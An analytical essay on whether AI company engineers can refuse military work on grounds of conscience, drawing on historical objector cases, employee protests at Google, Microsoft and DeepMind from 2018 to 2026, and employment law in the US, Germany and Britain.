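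In December 2002, Israel's Supreme Court ruled against eight selective objectors, reservists who were willing to defend Israel but not to serve in the occupied territories. The army had jailed them for refusing. One of them, David Zonshein, had helped start a public letter of refusal that January, which about fifty reservists signed at first and more than 500 eventually signed. Aharon Barak, the court's president, accepted that their consciences might be as troubled as any pacifist's, but he was concerned about the army as a whole. He reasoned that selective objectors would be far more numerous than pacifists, and that exempting them would make other families feel the state was discriminating "between blood and blood". Soldiers had refused to serve in Lebanon and were now refusing to serve in the West Bank, he noted, and in future they might refuse to remove settlers. He thought the army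 could split into units that each served only where its members approved.

Barak's prediction was partly right, because in 2005 some religious soldiers did refuse orders to evacuate settlers from Gaza. His argument is stronger than Marshall's because better hearings would not answer it. But it depends heavily on circumstances in Israel, where most Jewish citizens serve in the army and are sent on missions that divide the country along political lines. A company does not have to hold a nation together, and when an engineer declines to work on a contract, a colleague does not usually have to risk his life in her place.

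Barak's example about settlers also applies to companies. A right to refuse on grounds of conscience has to cover refusals that its campaigners dislike. If one engineer may decline work for Israel's army, another may decline work for Ukraine's.

### Major Pfaff

The case closest to an AI engineer's is that of Florian Pfaff, a career officer in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. He worked on a software project called SASPF, according to Humanistische Union's *HU macht Radio* (2007). The project was moving the military to standard business software for supplies, personnel and accounts. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, Germany stayed out of the fighting but let their aircraft cross its territory and guarded American bases. Pfaff thought the invasion was illegal and feared that his software would help it.

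He talked to the army chaplain, the unit doctor and parliament's commissioner for the armed forces to hear counter-arguments and find out whether he was completely mistaken, according to Hebeler's legal commentary on the judgment, *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*. He also spent a week in an army hospital, where psychiatrists examined him and found nothing wrong. Hebeler writes that he asked for the examination himself, but the strongly anti-war World Socialist Web Site (2005) blames the doctor for it and compares it to Stalinist treatment of dissidents.

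Pfaff asked his superior whether the software might support German involvement in the war. The superior could not rule it out and would not discuss whether the war was legal. The unit's legal adviser threatened Pfaff with demotion and dismissal. When Pfaff pressed him on the law, the adviser asked the defence ministry for an answer. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the ministry replied that Germany had obligations to its NATO allies, and that it was an open question whether the invasion had needed another Security Council resolution.

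In April 2003 Pfaff twice refused orders to continue. A military court demoted him to captain in February 2004, as Deutsche Welle's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) reports. He appealed, and so did the military's lawyer, who wanted him out of the armed forces. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him and restored his rank.

The judges relied on the constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience. They held that a soldier keeps this freedom throughout his service and can invoke it against a single order, even if, like Pfaff, he has not applied for recognition as a conscientious objector and is still willing in principle to fight. They then applied the German test of conscience that Munich's labour court later used for the tram driver. Schultz stresses in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that this test does not depend on whether the decision is right.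 According to Narr (2006), in *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam*, a pamphlet that welcomes the ruling, the judges looked for "seriousness, depth" and a refusal to bargain over the point. Their evidence was what the man had said and done before and during the dispute, his general credibility and his readiness to take the consequences. Pfaff had been through months of conversations and had put his career at risk.

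The court also said that a soldier must raise his difficulty early and press for a solution. His superiors must take it seriously, tell him as fully as possible about the relevant facts and, if his conscience still forbids the task, offer him an alternative that does not violate it. Pfaff's superiors had done none of this properly. Hebeler concludes that bad personnel management decided the case, because apparently nobody had checked whether the army could move him to other work.

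Nearly thirty of the judgment's 126 pages concern the legality of the war. The judges found "grave concerns" under international law about the war and Germany's support for it. Schultz shows that they did not rule the war illegal, though many readers thought they had. The judges listed seven other grounds on which a soldier may or must disobey, including that the order would further a war of aggression, but left all of them undecided. Schultz thinks this shifted the burden onto the individual soldier, who has to rely on his conscience because the court would not settle the law.

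Hebeler considers the thirty pages a mistake, because on the court's own test only Pfaff's sincerity mattered. He argues that the court needed at most to note that lawyers disagreed about the war, which made it easier to believe that Pfaff was troubled by it. This seems right, and Hebeler's approach protects objectors as well as governments. If judges had to agree with an objector about a war before excusing him, the protection would last only as long as they shared his opinion. Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, gives the doubts more weight. He summarizes the holding as requiring the army to offer Pfaff tasks unrelated to a war he "reasonably believed to be illegal".

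The defence ministry resisted the ruling in internal guidance to its legal advisers, which Humanistische Union's hostile *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) quotes at length. The ministry wrote that there had been no genuine decision of conscience in Pfaff's case, and that other decisions "with a political background" should probably be judged the same way. It argued that a future burden on conscience needed some degree of probability, not just possibility. It also reminded its advisers that professional soldiers accept the risks of the job voluntarily. In parliament, opposition deputies accused the ministry of reversing the judgment's meaning. Deutscher Bundestag's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006) records the government's reply that the quotations were out of context and that it would not take a position on the legality of the war.

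The first of these complaints is weak, because Pfaff's decision, like most decisions about war, concerned a political matter but rested on moral grounds. The complaint about probability is much stronger. Software for stores and accounting supports whatever an army does, so on Pfaff's reasoning a soldier could refuse to maintain almost anything, including the canteen's ordering system. But the ministry knew far more than Pfaff about where the software would go. If an employer cannot or will not say how likely a use is, it is hard to fault the employee for assuming it may happen.

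The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey* collects German newspapers' arguments over whether an army could function if soldiers could refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Kurt Kister of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* thought soldiers should have the right to leave the forces over a war they opposed, but not to judge each order by their own reading of international law. The retired general Jörg Schönbohm worried about what Germany's allies would think. Hebeler expected no flood of refusals, because the court had made a conflict of conscience quite hard to prove, and none seems to have followed. In 2007 Jürgen Rose, a lieutenant colonel, asked to be excused from work connected with sending Tornado aircraft to Afghanistan, and the Bundeswehr moved him to another department without the two years in court that the earlier case had taken.

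Kister's solution would require nothing new of an AI company, since its engineers can already resign. The Pfaff ruling gives objectors more, because they keep their jobs and the employer has to look for other work for them.

### Joseph Rotblat

Scientists who refuse to work on a weapon often agreed to at first, for a reason that later ceased to apply. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, at Los Alamos. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. At the end of the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb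 programme, and he asked to leave.

American security officers had a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him leave the Manhattan Project on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He told them he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland and who did not survive the war. He sailed back to Britain just before Christmas 1944, and most accounts call him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He moved into medical physics, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' disarmament movement he had helped found.

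In Marshall's terms, Rotblat's willingness to work on the bomb was "subject to nullification by changing events". His principle did not change, though. He would help build the bomb to deter a German one, but not once there was no German bomb to deter. An official could have recorded that condition in a sentence in 1944 and checked it against intelligence reports a few months later. Rotblat was lucky that everybody at Los Alamos knew what the work was for.

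### Engineers' objections, from clearer to vaguer

How well an objection would work in practice depends on how exactly the engineer can say what she refuses and how reliably someone else can find out whether a given task falls under it. An objection can do well on one and badly on the other.

| She refuses to work | How clearly can she state it? | How could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| for a particular customer | Very clearly | By reading the contract |
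| on autonomous weapons | Clearly, except at the edges | From the design, if she works on the weapon itself |
| in support of a particular war | Clearly | Only if the customer reveals where it uses the software |
| on mass surveillance | Vaguely, unless she sets a threshold | Seldom, because agencies keep such uses secret |

An objection to a particular customer is the easiest to administer, because the customer's name is on the contract and a manager can comply without understanding the objection. Resellers and subcontractors complicate this, but a company can usually trace them. It is harder to establish that the objection is one of conscience, because refusing one government's business looks more like ordinary politics than other objections do. An engineer who objects to Israel's army, for example, should be ready to say what that army would have to stop doing before she would work for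 it. Her answer would be the best evidence that she is acting on principle. Without it, her employer may suspect hostility to a nation, which in some countries could raise questions of discrimination.

Of these objections, the one to autonomous weapons is the easiest to define, as long as it concerns systems built for that purpose. The organisers at DeepMind who worry about automated killing have chosen this objection. The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and an engineer could adopt that definition as the limit of what she will do. She would still need to say beforehand how much human judgement is enough, because engineers will disagree about whether a person with twenty seconds to approve each target a machine proposes is still deciding. She must also say whether she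 will work on parts, since a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs could guide a missile or count lorries at a border crossing.

Someone who objects to one war has to find out whether a piece of software serves it. That was the difficulty in Pfaff's case, and his superior, in the same army, could not tell him. An engineer at a company is in a worse position, because her customer may be a foreign defence ministry that owes her no explanation. When Google agreed to the use of Gemini on classified networks, it accepted that some uses would be secret. The engineer could rely on probability, as the German ministry suggested, and ask to avoid work that is likely to be used in the war. But someone would have to estimate that likelihood, and an employer that wants the contract has a motive to underestimate it.

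An objection to mass surveillance is the hardest to apply, because police and intelligence agencies use the same tools to follow one suspect under a warrant and to search the messages of millions. The two uses differ in how many people they include and what a court has allowed. Google's contract permits "any lawful purpose", so an engineer who objects to surveillance that the law allows has to set her own limit, such as no searches of people who aren't suspected of anything. Contractual safeguards of the kind Alex Turner wanted would bind the customer whichever engineer did the work, and she wouldn't have to guess what an intelligence agency was doing with her code.

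## What happened when AI workers refused military projects, 2018 to 2026

Employees of large technology companies have objected to military contracts many times since 2018, usually by asking the company to drop the contract. Very few have refused an assigned task. An employer can excuse an engineer from a task, as Selective Service excused men from the army, but if she objects to the contract itself, moving her to another team does not resolve her objection.

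### Project Maven and the air gap

In 2017 Google took a small part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Most employees learned of it only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned.

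Managers at first defended the work, saying that the software only picked out images for a person to look at. That June they told staff that Google would let the contract expire. Days later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The protest led Google to leave the project, but according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the defence software company Palantir took over the work, which had been worth a few million dollars to Google and has since grown into a $13 billion business.

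Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused their managers' request to build an "air gap", a way to run Google's software on machines cut off from the internet. Google needed the feature to win secret government work. After hearing the engineers' objections, a senior executive postponed it. Colleagues admired the engineers and called them the Group of Nine, and there is no report that Google punished them.

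This is the clearest refusal of a task in the period, and it worked for a while. But the nine were senior people who acted together while thousands of colleagues were already protesting, so their case is weak evidence of how a manager would treat one junior engineer who refused alone. The refusal also only delayed the work, since the Pentagon can now use Google's Gemini models on air-gapped classified networks.

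### Microsoft's offer of a transfer

In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion contract to run the Pentagon's cloud computing, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Some Microsoft employees published a letter asking their company to withdraw too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in a blog post that the company would keep selling technology to the US military. He added that it supported "talent mobility" for employees who wanted to work on a different project or team "for whatever reason".

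No other large technology company seems to have come as close to publicly offering alternative service. Smith's offer required no test of sincerity or rule about which objections count, because anyone could ask to move for any reason. But he was describing ordinary job changes inside a big company. He did not promise that a suitable job would be open, that a manager would release the employee, or that the employee's pay and prospects would stay the same.

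Four months later, Microsoft employees protested against a $479 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens headset for soldiers. Some had worked on the headset before the army wanted it, expecting it to help architects and surgeons. They wrote that Smith's offer to let employees move off military projects ignored the fact that workers "are not properly informed of the use of their work".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, kept the contract. He said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedom. His argument is serious, and the employees' letter did not really answer it, but it concerns only whom Microsoft should supply. Nadella could have guaranteed a transfer to anyone who wanted one without changing his view.

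### The dismissals of 2024 and 2025

Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to provide Israel's government with cloud computing under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. After the war in Gaza began, some Google employees campaigned to end the contract. In March 2024 an engineer interrupted a speech by the head of Google's Israeli business, shouting that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide". Google dismissed him for interrupting the speech.

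On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more over the following week, saying the workers had stopped colleagues from working. Some of those dismissed said they had taken no part in the sit-ins. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

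In 2025 Microsoft also dismissed employees who had protested. In April it dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer who had interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event to protest against its sales to Israel's military. Managers told her in writing that she could have raised her concerns privately. In May the company dismissed Joe Lopez, who had interrupted a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In August it dismissed four more people after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

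Most employers would dismiss somebody who occupied the president's office, whatever the cause. The dismissals show that neither Google nor Microsoft accepted a moral objection as an excuse for disruption, but not that either would punish a quiet refusal. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the newspaper. The protesters, who had campaigned for more than a year, could reasonably claim some credit too.

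### Google removes its weapons pledge

Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. That June, a senior executive assured staff that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

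On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The original principles had listed applications that Google would not pursue. Turner explains that under the new principles the company asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that nothing had changed about the principles, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the list.

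Google's pledge not to build weapons had in effect accommodated its whole staff. While it was in force, no engineer there had to refuse such work individually or prove that she was sincere. After Google dropped it, objectors had to bargain for protection one by one or through a union, which led to the demand at DeepMind for a right to refuse work on moral grounds.

### Two letters in 2026

In late February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was pitting the companies against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. More than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI signed in the first days, and hundreds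 more signed later.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. At least one senior employee resigned, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

On Monday 27 April more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They reasoned that Google could not see what the Pentagon did on secret networks, so it could only be sure of avoiding harm by staying off them. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place.

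They were too late, or nearly so. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day. The company did not announce it to staff, and Turner heard about it in a group chat shortly before midnight.

By early May about 1,000 people had signed, a quarter of the number who signed over Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened employees and managers believe AI may replace engineers. She also says that after 2018 Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues hadn't signed because they didn't know about the deal or the letter. Pichai had an excuse in 2026 that he lacked in 2018, since most of Google's main competitors had accepted similar terms.

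### The wording of Google's contract

Google has not published the contract. *The Information*, a technology news site, obtained some of its wording, and other outlets repeated what it found. The main reported terms are these:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that two uses are not intended and "should not" happen "without appropriate human oversight and control". One is "domestic mass surveillance" and the other is autonomous weapons, including systems that pick targets.
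- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

"Should not" expresses an expectation, and lawyers who have studied the reported wording doubt that it binds the Pentagon to anything. If the phrase about human oversight applies to both uses, the Pentagon can also conduct domestic mass surveillance with "appropriate" oversight, a term the contract reportedly doesn't define. The limit on domestic surveillance doesn't cover people outside the United States, including most of the staff in DeepMind's London office.

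Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might weaken the guarantee. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claims it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

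Google says it still opposes both uses without proper human oversight. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but in February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. The company officially blamed a lack of resources, although records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

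The review suggests that Google will still turn down a product designed for fighting. Its managers appear to think that selling access to a general-purpose model is different, even on networks the Pentagon uses to plan missions and choose targets. An engineer on the drone project would have had a specific task to refuse, whereas engineers who improve Gemini can object only to the contract.

### Why Alex Turner left

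Turner's campaign initially focused on immigration enforcement. In January 2026 federal officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use of their models, he turned to trying to stop a military deal.

He thought that Google would not care much if 100 research engineers resigned, but that it needed to keep Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a private petition asking Dean to act, and Turner had lunch with Dean in March. By then, Dean had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google.

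Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal. Its contract terms would forbid autonomous targeting without human control but allow uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. If management overruled the review body, the company would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy officials. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic, but Turner never received a verdict.

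Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 without another job. "When Google signed, I just couldn't do any more work," he wrote. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of his account, he concludes that society can't rely on principled people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

Turner's account is detailed and candid about his own failures, but it gives only his side. He supposes that Dean never threatened to resign, because the final contract contained no binding limits. That is weak evidence, since Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. Dean left Google in August, and no public explanation linked his departure to the contract. The title of Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, suggests other causes. When Turner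 wrote, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android.

Nothing in Turner's long account suggests that he asked for different work, and it is hard to see what other work Google could have offered him. He was already a safety researcher, and a transfer would not have given him the different contract he wanted.

### Why Sofia Liguori left

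Liguori knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in 2023. She learned about it while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking how they could claim to do "AI for good" without discussing it. A senior manager turned down her request to raise Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" because they broke a rule against aggressive language.

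She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She told Steinhorn that DeepMind's contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she went much further, writing that she no longer believed the general-purpose AI her company was racing to build would do more good than harm in the present world.

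An employer could not have met Liguori's objection by offering her another project, because her work on the electrical grid was already the kind an objector might ask for. She was closer to the absolutists of the 1940s, who thought that a useful assignment only helped the system they opposed, than to DeVault, who wanted a better assignment.

Liguori risked being sued for speaking publicly, because her contract banned her from criticising DeepMind for life. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticise it. Liguori failed to end Google's contracts with Israel, but she made it safer for others who leave to explain why.

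### The union campaign at DeepMind

The campaign grew out of the pledge's removal in February 2025 and became public because of the April contract. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. Nolan points out that DeepMind's staff as a whole did not vote. Published reports don't give the number of members, so the 98% is very weak evidence of what most employees think.

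The organisers asked Google to jointly recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, a larger general union. They also wanted Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give workers the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They gave management ten working days to answer.

On 19 May DeepMind's leadership rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two unions and management then met over several months without reaching an agreement. John Chadfield, the national officer for technology workers at the Communication Workers Union, said that management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides of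 the question.

On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report. If they win a ballot, Google will have to recognise them. Ten days earlier, Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) had reported that Google would let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access.

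When Steinhorn wrote on 1 December, no ballot had taken place and no date was public, but the organisers expected a ballot in the coming months. They hoped that more than half the office would vote and that most voters would say yes. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, a simple majority of the votes is enough. The old rules also required yes votes from at least 40% of the workers whom the union would represent.

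The committee may first have to decide who those workers are. *WIRED* reported roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. A similar disagreement has already delayed the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff, who belong to the same branch of the Communication Workers Union. The staff and their employer could not agree on who belonged in the group, so the question went to the committee for a hearing on 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

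### What a British union can bargain over

Winning the ballot would not give workers the right to refuse military projects. According to the organisers, management considers the choice of projects to be outside bargaining. Google took a similar line in May, when it told the news agency AFP that it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

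Management is right about what the law can force Google to do. If a union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines collective bargaining as negotiations over "pay, hours and holidays". Google would have to negotiate on those subjects but could lawfully decline to discuss anything else.

But the same paragraph allows an employer and a union to agree on a longer list. Management is wrong if it means that bargaining cannot cover the choice of projects. Section 178 of the Act, which describes the subjects of collective agreements in general, includes the "allocation of work or the duties of employment" between workers. A rule letting an engineer decline one project and move to another fits that description well, but cancelling the Pentagon contract does not, because it concerns what the company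 sells and to whom.

Courts have interpreted the list of compulsory bargaining topics fairly broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that the airline Jet2 had to negotiate with its pilots' union over how it drew up rosters, even if the result would not become part of the pilots' contracts. A union at DeepMind could use that ruling to argue that Google must at least discuss whether people keep their pay when they change projects on moral grounds. No court seems to have considered this argument, and if it succeeded, it would protect an engineer's salary but give her no right to change projects.

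The distinction between tasks and contracts also affects strikes. In May the Communication Workers Union spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. British law protects a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters on a list like the one in section 178. In 1983 the Court of Appeal refused to protect telephone engineers who would not connect a private competitor to the network, because it thought their dispute was mainly with the government's policy of opening the market. A union that called a strike to make Google drop its military customers could lose protection for the same reason. A strike about reassigning people who object would be much more likely to be protected.

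The right to refuse is therefore the easiest of the campaign's political demands to turn into an ordinary workplace agreement, although it would not satisfy members who want the contracts to end. Google has no duty to grant it, but may prefer granting it to losing researchers it would struggle to replace.

### Who moved, who left and who lost their jobs

| Episode | What people did | Moved to other work | Left in protest | Dismissed |
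|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven (2018) | About 4,000 signed a letter | No known case | About a dozen | No known case |
| Google, air gap (2018) | Nine refused a task | Google postponed the task | No known case | No known case |
| Microsoft (2018–19) | Employees signed letters | Offered; no known case | No known case | No known case |
| Google, Nimbus (2024) | Dozens joined sit-ins | No known case | Not clear | About 50 |
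| Microsoft, Israel (2025) | A few disrupted events or occupied an office | No known case | At least one | At least six |
| Google, Pentagon (2026) | About 1,000 signed a letter | No known case | Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori | No known case |

Most of the workers Google and Microsoft fired had caused a disruption, or the companies said they had. Neither company is known to have fired anyone just for signing one of these letters, though a third of the Google signers in April stayed anonymous for fear of it. The engineers who resigned in 2026 are not publicly known to have refused an assignment.

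The column on reassignment is nearly empty, which is harder to interpret. People who resign in protest write essays and give interviews, but people who change teams have good reasons to keep quiet, especially if they want a promotion. Managers at large technology companies also often approve transfers without recording a moral reason. Some engineers at Google and Microsoft have probably avoided military work by telling their managers that they wanted a change.

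## What the law requires of an employer when a worker refuses a weapons task

An engineer who doesn't want to work on weapons can ask to change teams, and managers at large companies often agree. The law matters when a manager says no and she refuses the task anyway. American, German and British courts use different rules to decide whether the company may then dismiss her, but in all three an employer that has no other work for her can do so.

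### Employment at will and Title VII

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A company may therefore fire an engineer for refusing to work on a missile that she thinks is immoral. Courts in many states protect employees who refuse to break the law, but building weapons for the government is legal.

The worker's best protection is Title VII, which covers employers with at least 15 employees. In 1972 Congress added a duty to accommodate religion by defining the word to include every aspect of a person's observance, practice and belief, unless the employer shows that it cannot reasonably accommodate them without "undue hardship" to its business. A deeply held secular moral conviction can also count as religion.

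The employee must show that she sincerely holds a belief that conflicts with a job requirement. The employer must then show that it tried in good faith to accommodate her and could not do so without undue hardship.

For decades employers found this easy. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), a dispute over Saturday work, the Supreme Court remarked that an airline need not bear more than a "de minimis", or trifling, cost. The case was mainly about seniority rights, but lower courts "latched on" to the phrase, as the justices later complained, quoted in Justia's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Postal Worker Who Quit Over Sunday Sabbath*.

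That postal worker was Gerald Groff, a mail carrier who believed Sundays were for worship and rest. The Postal Service disciplined him for refusing Sunday shifts, and he resigned and sued. According to JD Supra, the Third Circuit ruled against him because excusing him had burdened his co-workers, disrupted the workflow and lowered morale. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the trifling-cost test. An employer must now show that an accommodation would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of ...", as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clarifies "Undue Hardship" Standard for Title VII Religious Accommodation Claims* reports.

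The justices did not say whether Groff should have had his Sundays off. They sent the case back to the lower court and warned, in a passage the National Postal Mail Handlers Union quotes for its members, that extra work or annoyance for co-workers counts against an accommodation only if it goes on to affect the business.

What counts as a substantial cost under the new standard depends on the size of the firm. Suppose moving an engineer off a weapons project takes two people three weeks of work, and each costs $400,000 a year. The move costs about $46,000, which Google could not plausibly call substantial. A start-up with 30 employees and an annual budget of $8 million might have to hire a replacement at $400,000 a year, or 5 per cent of its budget, and would have a much better defence.

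An engineer's request is also easier to accommodate than Groff's in one respect, because she wants different work rather than days off, and the company still gets a full week from her. But if she is the only person who understands part of the system, losing her from the project could delay a contract, and a court would take that delay into account.

### Draft forms at the post office

In 1980 the United States resumed registering young men for a possible draft, and the Postal Service agreed to help. Its clerks had to hand out the forms, check each man's identification and accept the completed paperwork. Diana McGinnis, a clerk in Berkeley, California, came from a Quaker family, and her father and brother had been recognised as conscientious objectors. She told her postmaster that she could not process the forms because she opposed conscription and war. She sent the young men who asked for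 one, about five a day, to another window.

A week later the postmaster saw her do this and ordered her to hand over the form herself. She refused, and the next day a supervisor gave her 30 days' notice of dismissal, after ten years in the job. In *McGinnis v. United States Postal Service* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped the dismissal while her claim went ahead, because it found she was very likely to win. The Postal Service had made almost no effort to accommodate her, although other post offices had already excused clerks with the same objection.

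The government argued that she might one day be the only clerk at a post office. She replied that this had never happened. The government also predicted that many other clerks would make similar requests, but the judge wanted "something more than mere speculation about what other employees might do". He was impressed that her union supported her, since its members would have to do the work she declined.

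Clerks brought similar suits in Indiana, in *Garman v. United States Postal Service* (1981), and in New York, in *Rosenthal v. United States Postal Service* (1981). The Ninth Circuit considered the wider dispute in *American Postal Workers Union v. Postmaster General* (1986). By then the Postal Service was offering objectors a transfer to jobs away from the windows, but the clerks wanted to stay at the windows and pass registrants to a colleague, as McGinnis had done. The court held that an employer need not choose the solution an employee prefers if its own offer removes the conflict and reasonably preserves her employment status.

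An AI company could therefore move an objecting engineer to a team she would not have picked, as long as her pay and standing stay about the same. A transfer that halved her salary would probably fail this test. A transfer to routine maintenance work at full pay is harder to judge, because she would keep her title but might be unemployable as a researcher in a few years.

### Eddie Thomas and the tank turrets

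Middle Tennessee State University's *Thomas v. Review Board of Indiana Employment Security Division* summarises the case of Eddie C. Thomas, who had no other job to move to at his company, unlike McGinnis, whose employer had other windows. Thomas was a Jehovah's Witness, and the Blaw-Knox company hired him to work in a foundry that made sheet steel for industry. He mentioned his religion on the application form and listed Bible study as a hobby, but he set no conditions on the work he would do.

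About a year later Blaw-Knox closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He realised on his first day that he was making weapons. He checked the company's notice board for other openings and found that every remaining department made weapons too. A friend at the plant, also a Witness, told him the work was not "unscriptural", but Thomas could not accept that. He asked the company to lay him off, and when it refused, he quit.

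Indiana denied Thomas unemployment benefits. The official who heard his claim accepted that he had quit for religious reasons, but state law required a "good cause" connected with the work. Thomas, who had no lawyer at the hearing, explained that he could return to making sheet steel with a clear conscience, even if someone later used the steel for arms. Indiana's supreme court ruled against him 3–2. It thought he was still struggling with his beliefs and had made a "personal philosophical choice" rather than a religious one.

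In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with one justice dissenting. The Court noted that some of the foundry's steel may well have ended up in tanks, but it declined to judge whether the line Thomas drew was reasonable. It also gave no weight to his friend's opinion, because members of a church often disagree and courts are not competent to judge who understands the faith correctly. Indiana had pressured Thomas to give up his religious practice by making him choose between that practice and his benefit. The state warned of mass resignations and of employers questioning applicants about their religion, but it had no evidence of either.

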